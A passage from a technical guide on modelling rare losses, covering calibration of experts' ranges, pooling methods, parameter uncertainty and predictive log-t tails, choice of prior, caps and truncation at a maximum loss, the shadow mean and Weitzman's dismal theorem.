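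*The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments* (Kelly and Mandel, 2024) is an independent test of the online course sold by Hubbard's company. The course takes three to four hours and combines feedback, the imaginary bet and an exercise in which trainees assume their answer is wrong and explain why. Before and after the course, 70 Canadian intelligence analysts gave 90% ranges for the populations of cities and answered true-or-false questions about which of two cities was larger.

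The analysts' ranges were significantly better calibrated after the course. On the true-or-false questions, however, the analysts were underconfident before the course and even more so afterwards. Improvement on one task did not predict improvement on the other. Kelly and Mandel concluded that the course had made analysts less confident in general, rather than better at judging how much they knew.

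A general loss of confidence is still useful to an analyst who needs wider ranges. But it could make an expert's ranges too wide if they were already right, which would exaggerate a lognormal's tail. The study also had no untrained comparison group. Most participants took the second test within five days of the course, so the study gives little evidence about lasting effects.

According to the course, calibrated people typically get 17 to 19 of 20 ranges right. That score is a weak check on the tail, because an expert whose ranges contain the true value only 80% of the time still has a 41% chance of getting 17 or more right. Treating that expert's ranges as 90% ranges understates the 99.9th percentile by a factor of more than three.

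### Widening by a measured hit rate

An analyst who knows an expert's hit rate can correct the ranges directly. If h is the measured hit rate of the expert's 90% ranges, and z(h) is the number of standard deviations either side of the mean that contain a share h of a normal distribution, then:

corrected sigma = original sigma × 1.645 / z(h)

For a hit rate of 80%, z(h) is 1.28, and the corrected 90% range in the example runs from $520,000 to $192 million. For a hit rate of 60%, the range runs from about $110,000 to $900 million.

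Hobor and colleagues used a related method, conformal prediction, that doesn't assume a bell curve. They took 30% of each model's answers, divided each error by the width of the model's range, and found the multiple of the width that would have covered 95% of the errors. Applying that multiple to the remaining answers brought most hit rates close to 95%. The method relies on new questions resembling the test questions, and a question about a company's worst cyberattack may not resemble one about blood pressure.

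There is some evidence that an expert's record is informative. Cooke and colleagues shuffled answers among the members of each panel 1,000 times to see how well the experts would score if they differed only by luck. In 20 of the 49 studies, the real panel's average accuracy was higher than in 95% of the shuffled versions. Luck alone would produce two or three such studies. Cooke developed the method these results support, but they do suggest that some experts are consistently better than others.

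A short record gives only a rough estimate of an expert's hit rate, however. An expert who gets 16 of 20 ranges right has a measured hit rate of 80%, with a 95% confidence interval from 56% to 94%. In the example, a hit rate of 56% gives a 99.9th percentile of about $90 billion, and a hit rate of 94% gives about $400 million.

### Pooling several experts

Analysts often combine the ranges of several experts. They can average the experts' percentiles, for instance by averaging the lower bounds and the upper bounds separately, or they can average the probabilities that the experts assign to exceeding a given loss.

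Suppose we add a second expert to the example. The table shows the pooled 99.9th percentile of severity for two possible second opinions, with a lognormal fitted to each expert's range.

| Pooling method | Second range: $5 million to $20 million | Second range: $10 million to $1 billion |
|---|---|---|
| First expert alone | $756 million | $756 million |
| Average the bounds, then fit a lognormal | $224 million | $4.2 billion |
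| Average the probabilities | $562 million | $5.6 billion |
| Lowest lower bound and highest upper bound | $756 million | $20.8 billion |

Averaging the experts' probabilities keeps more of the tail than averaging the bounds of their ranges. With n equally weighted experts, the averaged probability of exceeding any given loss is at least 1/n of the probability given by the most pessimistic expert, so an expert with a narrow range can shrink that tail but not remove it. If the analyst averages the bounds instead, the narrow range makes the whole distribution narrower.

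Cooke (2022), in *Averaging quantiles, variance shrinkage, and overconfidence*, proves a general version of this for variances:

variance after averaging probabilities = average of the experts' variances + variance of the experts' means

variance after averaging percentiles ≤ average of the experts' variances

Disagreement among experts about the typical loss widens the combined distribution when their probabilities are averaged, but not when their percentiles are averaged. The difference also appears in Cooke's data, where a test at the 5% level rejected the calibration of the averaged percentiles in 28 of 49 studies, compared with two for averaged probabilities.

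*Is It Better to Average Probabilities or Quantiles?* (Lichtendahl, Grushka-Cockayne and Winkler, 2013) defends averaging percentiles. It shows that this method gives the same mean as averaging probabilities and always a narrower forecast, which can still be the better one. The paper's data are forecasts of economic growth and inflation, for which a narrow forecast near the truth is valuable. A missing tail is more harmful in a loss model used to estimate a one-in-a-thousand event.

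Combining experts' ranges by taking the most extreme bounds can make the result too wide. Park and Budescu describe a study in which 59 analysts at an Asian brokerage gave 90% ranges for financial forecasts. With groups of 20, the extreme bounds contained the actual value close to 100% of the time, while averaged bounds were still overconfident. Averaging probabilities reduced the overconfidence significantly. In their own analysis of other data, Park and Budescu preferred a compromise that takes the first quartile of the lower bounds and the third quartile of the upper bounds.

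The analyst can also give more weight to experts with better records. Cooke and colleagues found that this scored better than equal weights in 42 of 49 studies when they tested the combined distributions on questions not used to set the weights. But the score favors narrow distributions as well as accurate ones, and equal weights were slightly better on accuracy alone. Equal weights are therefore a reasonable default for the far tail unless the experts' records differ greatly. No weighting can restore the tail if every expert gives a narrow range around the same wrong value.

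### Percentiles beyond the 95th

General-knowledge tests measure how often the correct answer falls outside an expert's range, but not how far outside. An expert could be perfectly calibrated at the 5th and 95th percentiles and still not know how large the worst losses are.

Testing higher percentiles directly takes many more questions. To be 95% confident that correct answers exceed an expert's 99th percentiles no more than 1% of the time, an analyst would need about 300 questions with no correct answer above the expert's figure. The 99.9th percentile would require about 3,000. Even then, the test would measure the expert's knowledge of facts such as distances and populations, which may be weak evidence of how well the expert can estimate rare losses.

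The available evidence suggests that calibration gets worse further into the tails. If errors followed a bell curve, the 50% ranges, which contained the true value a third of the time, would be about 1.6 times too narrow, and the 98% ranges, which missed it 20% to 50% of the time, would be 1.8 to 3.4 times too narrow. Epstein and colleagues found a similar pattern in GPT-4o-mini, whose 90% ranges contained the true value 63% of the time and whose 99% ranges contained it 64% of the time. A correction measured on its 90% ranges would therefore have been too small for its 99% ranges.

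## Uncertainty about the parameters

Even a well-calibrated expert or a good set of loss records gives only an estimate of sigma. The simulations so far have fixed sigma at that estimate. Allowing for other values sigma might have makes the far tail larger, even when the estimate is the best available.

### Two sources of uncertainty

Losses vary from one event to the next, so even someone who knew the exact mu and sigma of an organisation's losses could not say what the next event would cost. Shevchenko (2008), in *Estimation of Operational Risk Capital Charge under Parameter Uncertainty*, calls this variation "process risk". Uncertainty about mu and sigma themselves is "parameter risk". More data reduce parameter risk but not process risk.

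A single fitted curve reflects only process risk. The lognormal with a sigma of 1.40 gives the chance of each loss assuming that sigma is 1.40. If the true value might be 1.1 or 1.9, neither the curve nor any simulation that draws from it includes that uncertainty.

### Averaging over possible curves

The analyst can include both risks by drawing a curve for every plausible pair of mu and sigma, giving each curve a weight for how plausible its parameters are, and averaging. The result is the predictive distribution. In symbols, if w(mu, sigma) is the weight:

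P(loss > x) = average of P(loss > x, given mu and sigma), weighted by w(mu, sigma)

Averaging the probabilities of several experts, as in the previous section, is the same operation with one curve per expert.

In the far tail, most of the averaged probability comes from the curves with a high sigma. Suppose the median loss is known to be $10 million, but sigma is equally likely to be 1.0 or 1.8. The average sigma is 1.4, and a lognormal with that sigma gives a 0.1% chance of a loss above $756 million. With a sigma of 1.0 the chance is only about 1 in 130,000, but with a sigma of 1.8 it is 0.81%. The average of the two chances is 0.41%, four times the chance with a sigma of 1.4. The 99.9th percentile rises from $756 million to $1.8 billion.

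The chance of an extreme loss can rise many times over when sigma is high but cannot fall below zero when sigma is low, so the two errors don't cancel. They roughly cancel nearer the middle of the curve, where the chance of a loss above $20 million is 30% for the average and 31% for the single curve. With a known median and a small uncertainty about sigma, averaging raises the chance of exceeding any loss above roughly the 92nd percentile. Taleb (2020), commenting in *On the Statistical Differences between Binary Forecasts and Real World Payoffs* on how people judge rare hazards such as floods, also notes that accounting for estimation error raises the probability of remote events.

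### Ten observed losses

When losses have been recorded, the analyst can use Bayes' rule to weight the possible parameter values. The analyst starts with a prior, which is a set of weights chosen before looking at the data, and multiplies each weight by the probability of the observed losses under the corresponding parameter values. The products, rescaled to sum to one, are the posterior.

Suppose an analyst has ten comparable losses with an estimated median of $10 million and a log-standard deviation of 1.40, so that the fitted lognormal is the one in the running example. With a standard prior that is flat in mu and proportional to 1/sigma, the predictive distribution has an exact formula:

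loss = exp(16.12 + 1.40 × √(1 + 1/10) × T)

T follows Student's t with 9 degrees of freedom, one fewer than the number of losses, so the predictive distribution is a log-t.

| Severity | Fitted lognormal | Predictive log-t |
|---|---|---|
| Median | $10 million | $10 million |
| 95th percentile | $100 million | $148 million |
| 99th percentile | $260 million | $630 million |
| 99.9th percentile | $756 million | $5.5 billion |
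| 99.99th percentile | $1.8 billion | $68 billion |
| Mean | $26.6 million | Infinite |

The 99.9th percentile of yearly loss, which is the 99th percentile of severity, more than doubles from $260 million to $630 million.

Almost all of the increase comes from uncertainty about sigma. If the analyst knew that sigma was 1.40 and was unsure only of mu, the 99.9th percentile of severity would be about $930 million. With ten losses, the 90% range for sigma is 1.02 to 2.30. If the median is held at $10 million, the 99.9th percentile is $235 million at the lower value of sigma and $12 billion at the upper value.

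The averaged curve has an infinite mean, even though each curve in the average has a finite mean. A lognormal's mean grows exponentially with the square of sigma, while the weight on high values of sigma falls only as a power of sigma (here the tenth). A larger sample of losses raises that power, but no finite sample makes the mean finite. Martin Weitzman's theorem about catastrophic climate losses depends on a similar effect.

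Pareto tails behave the same way. Suppose the tail index of 1.5 in the earlier spliced curve came from ten losses above $100 million. The fitted tail puts 0.1% of such losses above $10 billion. With the flat prior that Shevchenko uses, the predictive tail puts 0.31% there, and its mean is infinite because some of the weight falls on tail indices at or below 1. He suggests allowing only values above 1, but the predictive mean is still infinite because the Pareto mean grows without limit as the tail index approaches 1. It is finite only if the weight also vanishes near 1, for example because the analyst sets a minimum of 1.1.

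A predictive distribution describes what the analyst should expect given the data, rather than estimating the true severity curve. If sigma is 1.40, only about one event in 300,000 costs more than $5.5 billion, but the analyst cannot know this from ten losses.

### Simulating in two stages

The analyst doesn't need the formula. A simulation gives the same answer if it draws the parameters first and then the losses, as Shevchenko sets out. For each simulated year of the running example, the program works as follows:

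1. Draw a number C from a chi-squared distribution with 9 degrees of freedom, which is the distribution of a sum of nine squared standard normal draws. Set sigma to 1.40 × √(9/C).
2. Draw mu from a normal distribution with a mean of 16.12 and a standard deviation of sigma / √10.
3. Simulate the year as before, using a lognormal with this mu and sigma for severity.

The program then draws new parameters for the next year. It would reproduce a single curve chosen at random if it kept one pair for the whole run, or the ordinary simulation if it used the fitted values every time. Drawing the parameters adds little computing time when the posterior has a known formula, as it does here. Otherwise the analyst can approximate the posterior with a normal distribution or sample from it numerically.

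The probability of an event is uncertain too, but in this example that uncertainty doesn't change the yearly curve. The yearly curve is the severity curve multiplied by the event probability, so if the analyst's uncertainties about the two are independent, only the average event probability matters. A probability known to be 10% gives the same curve as one that is equally likely to be 5% or 15%.

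In step 1, C has to be in the denominator. Putting it in the numerator assumes that the true sigma scatters around the estimate in the same way that estimates scatter around the true sigma. Fröhlich and Weng (2017), in *Parameter uncertainty for integrated risk capital calculations based on normally distributed subrisks*, tested this shortcut on a normally distributed risk with ten observations. Capital that should have been enough 99.5% of the time was enough 99.22% of the time. The shortcut describes how estimates would vary if the true sigma were fixed and the data were redrawn, but a firm has one fixed set of data and an unknown sigma, as Fröhlich and Weng (2018) explain in *Parameter uncertainty and reserve risk under Solvency II*. They find that bootstrapping, which resamples the data and refits the curve many times, misses the 99.5% target for insurers' reserves for this reason.

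Some analysts prefer to report the fitted percentile with a confidence interval and to hold capital at the interval's upper end. Shevchenko objects that this requires a second confidence level, and that 95% would be hard to justify for an estimate of the 99.9th percentile. The predictive distribution avoids this choice because it gives a single figure.

### How far the capital figure rises

Shevchenko measured the effect of parameter uncertainty on Basel II capital, the 99.9th percentile of yearly loss. He simulated an average of ten losses a year from a lognormal with a mu of 1 and a sigma of 2, so he knew the true capital was about 4,900. He then calculated capital from growing amounts of data, once with the fitted parameters and once with the predictive distribution. The increases in the last column are calculated from his rounded results.

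| Years of data | Losses | Fitted parameters | Predictive distribution | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 43 | 800 | 2,100 | 160% |
| 10 | 101 | 2,400 | 3,800 | 58% |
| 15 | 150 | 3,600 | 5,000 | 39% |
| 20 | 204 | 3,100 | 3,800 | 23% |
| 40 | 391 | 3,700 | 4,100 | 11% |
| 60 | 609 | 3,900 | 4,200 | 8% |
| 80 | 797 | 3,500 | 3,600 | 3% |
| 100 | 1,015 | 3,900 | 4,000 | 3% |
| 200 | 2,019 | 4,400 | 4,500 | 2% |
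| 400 | 4,003 | 4,900 | 4,900 | 0% |

These figures come from one simulated history whose early losses happened to be small. With 43 losses, even the predictive figure is less than half the true one, so allowing for parameter uncertainty is not enough to make up for an unrepresentative sample. When Shevchenko repeated the exercise 100 times, the gap between the two methods at about 400 losses averaged roughly 10% of the true figure.

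Missing records make the problem worse. Luo, Shevchenko and Donnelly (2007), in *Addressing the Impact of Data Truncation and Parameter Uncertainty on Operational Risk*, simulated four years of losses and deleted those below a reporting threshold that removes 10% of losses on average, which left 62. They fitted the remaining losses in three ways:

| Treatment of the missing losses | Fitted parameters | Predictive distribution | Increase |
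|---|---|---|---|
| Corrected for the threshold | 18,000 | 51,000 | 180% |
| Lognormal shifted to start at the threshold | 22,000 | 32,000 | 47% |
| Threshold ignored | 8,400 | 12,000 | 37% |

The corrected fit has to infer the unrecorded losses, so its estimate of sigma is less certain (a standard error of 0.23, compared with 0.14 when the analyst ignores the threshold). The shifted lognormal looks like the cautious choice only when parameter uncertainty is left out. It then gives the highest figure, but once that uncertainty is included, its figure is well below that of the corrected fit. A rough calculation from the true parameters gives about 50,000. The corrected fit's figure is close to this partly by luck, since it too comes from a single sample.

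Organisations seldom have records of even 43 losses from a rare event. If the yearly chance of a loss is 10%, one organisation would take about a century, on average, to record ten. Data from similar organisations can help, but some sectors have few recorded losses. The Advisen records that Peters and colleagues used contain 1,027 cyber losses with the necessary details for finance and insurance, but only seven for mining and two for agriculture.

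Even a long record of losses leaves some parameter uncertainty, because laws, technology and the economy change while the losses accumulate. Luo and colleagues suggest keeping the standard errors above some minimum however many losses there are, and cite the Swiss Solvency Test for insurers as a precedent.

### How often capital from a fitted curve falls short

A direct test of a method for setting capital is how often the next loss exceeds the capital it sets. The test must treat both the past data and the next loss as random. Gerrard and Tsanakas used this test in *Failure probability under parameter uncertainty* (2011). According to Fröhlich and Weng, capital set from a point estimate fails the test, while Gerrard and Tsanakas proved that a predictive distribution with the 1/sigma prior passes it exactly for a normally distributed risk.

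Fröhlich and Weng ran the test on the sum of two independent, normally distributed risks, with a target of 99.5%, the level European insurers must meet. The ranges below cover three ratios between the sizes of the two risks.

| Observations of each risk | Capital sufficient: point estimates | Capital sufficient: parameter uncertainty included |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 10 | 96.19% to 98.46% | 99.31% to 99.54% |
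| 10 and 10 | 98.22% to 98.78% | 99.49% to 99.54% |
| 10 and 20 | 98.21% to 99.05% | 99.50% to 99.51% |

With ten observations of each risk, an insurer that used point estimates would run short between once in 56 and once in 82 years, while the rule allows only once in 200. The second method needed a correction when risks were added together. Without it, adding two correctly modelled risks gave slightly too much capital, enough to cover losses up to 99.82% of the time.

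These risks are normal, but the result for one risk also applies to a single lognormal loss, because a loss exceeds the capital exactly when its logarithm exceeds the logarithm of the capital. When severity is fitted to ten losses, a new loss has a 0.82% chance of exceeding the fitted 99.9th percentile, about eight times the intended 0.1%. The yearly loss exceeds its fitted 99.9th percentile about once in 370 years instead of once in 1,000. The result does not apply to years with several lognormal losses, because the logarithm of their sum is not normal.

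### The choice of prior

The predictive tail depends on the prior, which the analyst chose, and with only ten losses the dependence is strong. The table compares three priors that are all meant to add no information. Each is flat in mu, but they weight sigma differently. The last column is the share of next losses that exceed the stated 99.9th percentile, averaged over all the samples of ten that might have arisen.

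| Weights on sigma | Degrees of freedom | 99.9th percentile of severity | Next loss exceeds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| All on the fitted value | None | $756 million | 0.82% |
| Jeffreys prior, 1/sigma² | 10 | $3.2 billion | 0.17% |
| 1/sigma | 9 | $5.5 billion | 0.10% |
| Flat in sigma² | 7 | $29 billion | 0.02% |

Shevchenko's experiments use the last of these priors. The choice of prior makes little difference with 400 losses, but with ten losses this one gives a percentile five times as high as the 1/sigma prior does.

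The first row answers the objection, because an analyst who uses a fitted curve is still choosing weights. In Shevchenko's framework, the fitted curve is the special case in which a single pair of parameters has all the weight. An analyst could justify that only by being certain of sigma before seeing any losses, and then no later loss could change the estimate. This assumption is the most extreme in the table, and its result is the furthest from the target.

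The last column can also guide the choice. Sweeting and Jewson (2026), in *The predictive discrepancy*, look for calibrating priors, under which events given a 1% probability happen about 1% of the time in repeated use. For any distribution defined by a location and a scale, the match is exact under the 1/sigma prior. The logarithm of a lognormal loss has such a distribution, so the log-t with 9 degrees of freedom is the calibrated choice for the ten losses.

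For many other distributions, no prior is exactly calibrated at every probability. Sweeting and Jewson therefore define a measure of overall miscalibration, the predictive discrepancy, and find the prior that minimises it near the fitted parameters. This prior often depends on the data, which strict Bayesians would not allow. They tested the method on the Lomax, a Pareto-type distribution, and found that calibration gets worse at the very small probabilities that matter for extreme losses. Giving those probabilities more weight in the measure should help. Insurance companies, which have a clear use for such priors, fund Jewson's research, but the result for the lognormal is long-established mathematics.

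Calibration also assumes that the analyst has chosen the right family of curves. If losses follow a power law, a calibrated prior for the lognormal's sigma does not correct the error.

An analyst with relevant outside knowledge can choose a better prior than any of these. Shevchenko expects priors based on industry data or expert opinion to reduce the increase in capital considerably. In the example, outside evidence equivalent to ten more losses with the same median and spread would lower the 99.9th percentile from $5.5 billion to about $1.7 billion.

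### When sigma comes from an expert's range

An expert's range has no sample size, so there is no formula for the degrees of freedom. Many analysts then treat sigma as exact, although they have less evidence for it than ten losses would provide. *Implementing Loss Distribution Approach for Operational Risk* (Shevchenko, 2009) calls scenario analysis, in which managers and risk experts give such opinions, "very subjective" and says banks should combine it with actual losses. If there are no actual losses, the analyst has to decide how much to rely on the expert's judgement.

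It helps to ask whether an expert's range already includes uncertainty about the parameters. An expert who is 90% sure that the next loss will fall between $1 million and $100 million may have allowed for not knowing what typical losses look like. The range then belongs to the predictive distribution, and widening it would count the same uncertainty twice. Or the expert may have pictured the spread of losses in an ordinary set of events, without considering that the picture might be wrong. In that case the range describes a single distribution with fixed parameters, and the analyst has to add the parameter uncertainty.

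An analyst can quantify the expert's knowledge by asking how many comparable events it is based on and treating the answer as a sample size. The table gives the 99.9th percentile of severity under both readings of the range, using the 1/sigma prior.

| Range worth this many losses | Uncertainty already in the range | Uncertainty added to the range |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $23 billion | $600 billion |
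| 10 | $2.2 billion | $5.5 billion |
| 20 | $1.2 billion | $1.7 billion |
| 30 | $1.0 billion | $1.3 billion |
| No limit | $756 million | $756 million |

The first column matches the expert's 5th and 95th percentiles exactly, but its tail is still longer than the lognormal's, because an average of lognormals with different sigmas has more probability in the far tail than a single lognormal with the same range. The sample size is itself a judgement, and few experts could say whether their knowledge is equivalent to five losses or ten. With a sample size of five, the second column reaches $600 billion, which mainly shows that five losses cannot determine a one-in-a-thousand event without a maximum or some outside evidence.

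An analyst who has tested the expert can use the test record instead. Suppose that, given this record, the true coverage of the expert's 90% ranges is equally likely to be 90%, 80% or 70%. Averaging the probabilities from the three corresponding lognormals gives a 99.9th percentile of $4.8 billion, compared with $2.6 billion if coverage is assumed to be 80%, the average of the three. Correcting the range to 80% coverage and treating the new sigma as exact would therefore still understate this percentile by almost half.

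## Setting a maximum possible loss

Some of the losses in the last section are larger than any ordinary organisation could lose. An analyst whose simulation produces a one-in-a-thousand loss of $600 billion needs to set a maximum. PERT and triangular distributions already have one. With an unbounded distribution, the analyst has to choose the maximum and decide how the simulation handles draws above it, and both choices can change the results.

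### Truncation, capping and redrawing

Let X be a severity drawn from the unbounded curve and H the maximum. Truncation cuts the curve off at H and rescales what remains so that the probabilities again sum to one. For any x below H:

P(loss > x) = (P(X > x) − P(X > H)) / (1 − P(X > H))

Capping records every loss above H as exactly H. The curve below H does not change:

P(loss > x) = P(X > x) for x below H, and zero from H upwards

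The probability that truncation spreads over smaller losses therefore stays at H, where the exceedance curve drops vertically to zero.

A program can truncate severities at H by discarding any draw above H and redrawing until it gets one below, which takes 1 / (1 − P(X > H)) draws on average. The accepted draws follow the truncation formula exactly. Discarding the whole simulated year instead makes events too rare, because it removes the event along with its severity. In the running example, with a maximum of $100 million, the yearly chance of an event would fall from 10% to 9.55%.

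The choice between truncation and capping matters most when the maximum is close to the percentile of interest. Capping the example's lognormal at $300 million gives a 99th percentile of $260 million, while truncating it there gives $191 million. Capping is appropriate when something stops a loss from growing further, as when an attacker has already stolen every record, and truncation is appropriate when the curve includes events that could not happen.

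The names are not consistent in the literature. In 2015, Taleb and Cirillo used "hard truncation" to mean cutting and rescaling. A year later, they used it to mean capping in *Expected shortfall estimation for apparently infinite-mean models of operational risk* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2016).

"Truncated" can also describe data from which small losses are missing. Dutta and Perry (2006), in *A Tale of Tails*, fitted a "truncated lognormal" to bank losses of $10,000 or more. That curve has a lower cut-off, T, and no maximum:

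P(loss > x) = P(X > x) / P(X > T) for x above T

Cutting off the low end of a lognormal raises the mean and leaves the upper tail unbounded, so an analyst who selects a "truncated lognormal" in software should check which end it cuts.

### When the maximum matters

The mean of the capped losses equals the area under the severity exceedance curve from zero to H. Raising the cap by a dollar therefore adds P(X > H) dollars to the mean, and a distant cap matters only if the curve is still high enough there. For a Pareto distribution with a smallest loss of theta and any alpha other than 1, the area is:

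capped mean = (H × P(X > H) − alpha × theta) / (1 − alpha)

The table applies this to three of the curves that match the expert's range of $1 million to $100 million. The figures are mean severities in millions of dollars.

| Maximum | Lognormal, capped | Log-logistic, capped | Pareto, capped | Pareto, truncated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | 26.4 | 28.9 | 30 | 19 |
| $10 billion | 26.6 | 33.6 | 71 | 45 |
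| $100 billion | 26.6 | 36.1 | 166 | 105 |
| $1 trillion | 26.6 | 37.4 | 382 | 244 |
| $10 trillion | 26.6 | 38.1 | 880 | 562 |
| None | 26.6 | 38.8 | Infinite | Infinite |

Capping losses at $1 billion lowers the lognormal's mean by only 1%. The mean of the Pareto, which has an alpha of 0.64, rises 29-fold as the cap goes from $1 billion to $10 trillion, so it depends mainly on the cap.

The mean also depends on how the maximum is imposed. For large maximums, truncating this Pareto gives a mean about 36% lower than capping it does. For the lognormal with a $1 billion maximum, the difference is only 2%.

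Percentiles are much less sensitive to the cap than the average loss is. Capping losses at H leaves every percentile below H unchanged, so any cap above $1.24 billion gives the same 99.9th percentile of yearly loss under the Pareto. An organisation that sets its reserves by that percentile could use a rough estimate for a cap well above it, but one that uses the average loss to decide how much to spend on safeguards would need a more precise estimate.

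### What can justify a limit

A limit may come from the physical world, a contract or the size of someone's assets, and each of these bounds a different quantity.

Physical limits are the firmest. A disease cannot kill more people than are alive, and a thief cannot steal more records than a company holds. Taleb and Cirillo also cite the energy available to an earthquake and the size of the planet as limits. Such limits usually apply to a count and not to money. The company's maximum loss, for example, also depends on the cost per record. If that cost has no clear ceiling, the analyst should cap the number of stolen records and model the cost per record separately.

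A physical limit can also be too far above observed losses to help much. In the records used in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (Cirillo and Taleb, 2015), the deadliest conflict relative to population killed about 19% of the people then alive. Deaths cannot exceed the whole population, but that limit is more than five times the highest share observed.

A contractual limit sets an exact maximum loss, but only for one party. Suppose an insurer covers the first $100 million of each event in the running example. Under the lognormal, the insurer pays an average of $20.9 million per event, and the organisation pays the remaining $5.7 million. Under the Pareto, the insurer pays an average of $12.2 million, and the organisation's average loss is infinite.

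Limits on single contracts also add up. Taleb and Cirillo point out that a reinsurer, which insures other insurers, may have many capped contracts exposed to the same source of risk. Fifty policies with limits of $20 million each could cost it $1 billion at once. Pal, Huang and colleagues (2021) say in *Aggregate Cyber-Risk Management in the IoT Age* that pooling independent cyber losses with extremely heavy tails does not work even when the losses are bounded. This can hold only while the bound is large relative to the number of losses in the pool, because the average of enough independent bounded losses always settles near its mean.

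A solvency limit exists because a firm cannot pay more than it has. In Cirillo and Taleb's example, a loss of $15 billion has the same effect on a bank worth $10 billion as a loss of $10 billion, because either one ruins it. They explicitly leave out any further losses that spread through the financial system.

Those further losses can make up most of the total. Suppose the organisation in the example has $500 million and society as a whole could lose up to $100 billion from one event. The table splits the mean severity between the organisation and society.

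| Curve | Organisation's loss, capped at $500 million | Loss to others, up to $100 billion | Share borne by others |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lognormal | $25.8 million | $0.9 million | 3% |
| Pareto | $23.1 million | $142.6 million | 86% |

Losses above the cap fall on creditors, customers, injured people or the public. Under the Pareto distribution, a safeguard that halves the yearly chance of an event saves the organisation about $1.2 million a year on average, but saves everyone combined $8.3 million. A solvency limit is the right maximum for setting a firm's own reserves, but a regulator, or anyone else who wants to know how much harm the event could do, needs a different one.

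A solvency limit can also hide a bad model. Dutta and Perry rejected distributions that fit well but gave unreasonable capital estimates, some of which exceeded a bank's assets. An analyst who had capped every loss at the bank's assets beforehand might not have noticed the problem.

### A method for heavy tails with a known bound

For losses whose maximum is too distant to show in the data, Cirillo and Taleb offer a way to estimate the mean. They stretch the bounded losses onto an unbounded scale, fit a heavy tail there and convert the result back. If Y is a loss between a minimum L and a maximum H, the stretched loss Z is:

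Z = L − H × ln((H − Y) / (H − L))

For losses far below H, Z is almost equal to Y. As Y approaches H, Z grows without limit. The analyst then proceeds as follows:

1. Choose H from outside knowledge, such as the world's population or a bank's value.
2. Convert every recorded loss to Z.
3. Fit a generalized Pareto distribution to the values of Z above a high threshold, which can have an infinite mean.
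4. Convert the fitted curve back with Y = H − (H − L) × exp(−(Z − L) / H) and calculate the mean, which is now finite.

They call the result the "shadow mean", because it is not visible in the data.

Cirillo and Taleb applied the method to 565 violent conflicts from the past 2,000 years, scaling deaths to today's population. They estimated a tail index of 0.63, almost the same as that of the running example's Pareto. Among conflicts with more than 145,000 deaths, the sample average was 17.7 million and the shadow mean was 36.9 million. Raising the bound from 7.2 billion people to 9 billion increased the shadow mean to 40.4 million. *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases* used the same method on 72 epidemics. For those with more than 200,000 deaths, the sample average was 13.9 million and the shadow mean was 20.1 million.

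Cirillo and Taleb also tested the method on 1,000 losses drawn from a truncated Pareto with a known mean of 5,940. The sample average was 3,516, while the method's estimate was 5,922. In an application to the Italian study of bank losses, halving the bound from €100 billion to €50 billion barely changed the 99th percentile for corporate finance but cut the average loss beyond it by 13%, from about €191 million to €166 million.

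Corral (2020), in *Finite-size scaling versus dual random variables and shadow moments*, objects that the stretching formula is arbitrary. Many other formulas leave small losses unchanged and respect the same maximum, and each gives a different mean. He kept the tail index from the epidemic study and changed only how the curve approaches the bound:

| How the tail ends | Mean deaths, epidemics above 200,000 |
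|---|---|
| Exponential decline, on a scale of 1% of the world's population | 2.6 million |
| Exponential decline, on a scale of the whole population | 16.0 million |
| Truncation at the world's population | 17.9 million |
| Cirillo and Taleb's formula | 25.7 million |

Corral also shows that Cirillo and Taleb's formula makes losses just below the maximum surprisingly common. In the running example, with a maximum of $10 billion, the formula puts 0.15% of events between $9 billion and $10 billion, compared with about 0.02% under the original Pareto. The formula gives a mean of $63 million, compared with $45 million for truncation and $71 million for capping. Truncation gives a lower mean than the formula in both Corral's simulations and the example, although Taleb and Cirillo had said it would give a higher one, particularly when alpha is below 1.

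Corral concludes that calculating these means is pointless, because the data do not show how the tail ends, and that analysts should use other measures of risk. That goes a little too far, because an analyst who must compare the cost of a safeguard with the average loss it prevents needs a mean. The method improves on a sample average when the bound is known and the tail follows a power law almost up to the bound. But the result depends on an assumption about losses near the bound, which nobody has observed, so the analyst should also show the mean under other assumptions.

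### The dismal theorem

In climate economics, the same difficulty led to a long argument about whether cost-benefit analysis can work at all. Weitzman (2009), in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, presented what became known as the dismal theorem. It adds something that the loss curves so far have left out, which is that a dollar is worth more to people who have little left. A simplified version rests on five premises:

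1. Warming follows a bell curve, but its spread is unknown and people have only limited data from which to learn it. Averaging over the possible spreads gives a heavy tail, as it did for sigma.
2. Nothing that people already know puts a narrow enough limit on the possible damage.
3. Damage reduces consumption, which approaches zero as warming increases.
4. The value of an extra unit of consumption, called marginal utility, grows without limit as consumption approaches zero. In the usual formula it is C^(−eta), where C is consumption and eta measures aversion to risk.
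5. Society judges policies by their expected effect on welfare.

Together these make the expected benefit of reducing warming infinite. Taken literally, this means society should give up almost all of its income to prevent even a little warming. In *Fat Tails, Thin Tails, and Climate Change Policy*, Pindyck (2010) doubts that anyone would read the theorem that way. He thinks a more useful reading is that ordinary cost-benefit analysis can badly underestimate the gains from cutting emissions, however many simulations it uses.

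Pindyck's example shows how the premises interact. He sets consumption to 1 / (1 + T), where T is warming in degrees Celsius, so marginal utility is (1 + T)^eta. He compares an exponential distribution for T with a Pareto-type distribution with an alpha of 4/3. Both give about a 10% chance of more than 4.5 degrees, but the chance of more than 10 degrees is 0.7% for the exponential and 4.1% for the Pareto. With an eta of 2, expected marginal utility is 13 times today's level for the exponential and infinite for the Pareto. Average warming under the Pareto is only 3 degrees, so the infinite result comes from the tail combined with the rising marginal utility of consumption.

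How heavy the tail must be to give an infinite result depends on how fast damage grows. *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, a later paper by Weitzman, describes a race in the extreme tail between falling probabilities and rising damages. In Pindyck's example, the result is infinite only for a power law with an alpha no greater than eta, although he writes that it is infinite for any fat-tailed distribution. A lognormal for warming would give a finite result, because all its moments are finite. If consumption instead fell exponentially with warming, marginal utility would be exp(eta × T), and its mean would be infinite for every heavy tail.

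### Replies to the theorem

The main replies accept the mathematics but reject a premise. William Nordhaus, whose climate model is among the best known in economics, replied in *An Analysis of the Dismal Theorem* (2009) that the theorem holds only under limited conditions. He objects to the third and fourth premises, because the result is infinite only if there is a large enough chance that consumption falls almost to zero and marginal utility rises without limit as it does. According to Pindyck, 10 degrees of warming reduces output by 19% in Nordhaus's model and by 91% in Pindyck's own deliberately severe formula. A floor under consumption makes the result finite, but milder damage alone does not if consumption can still approach zero at higher temperatures.

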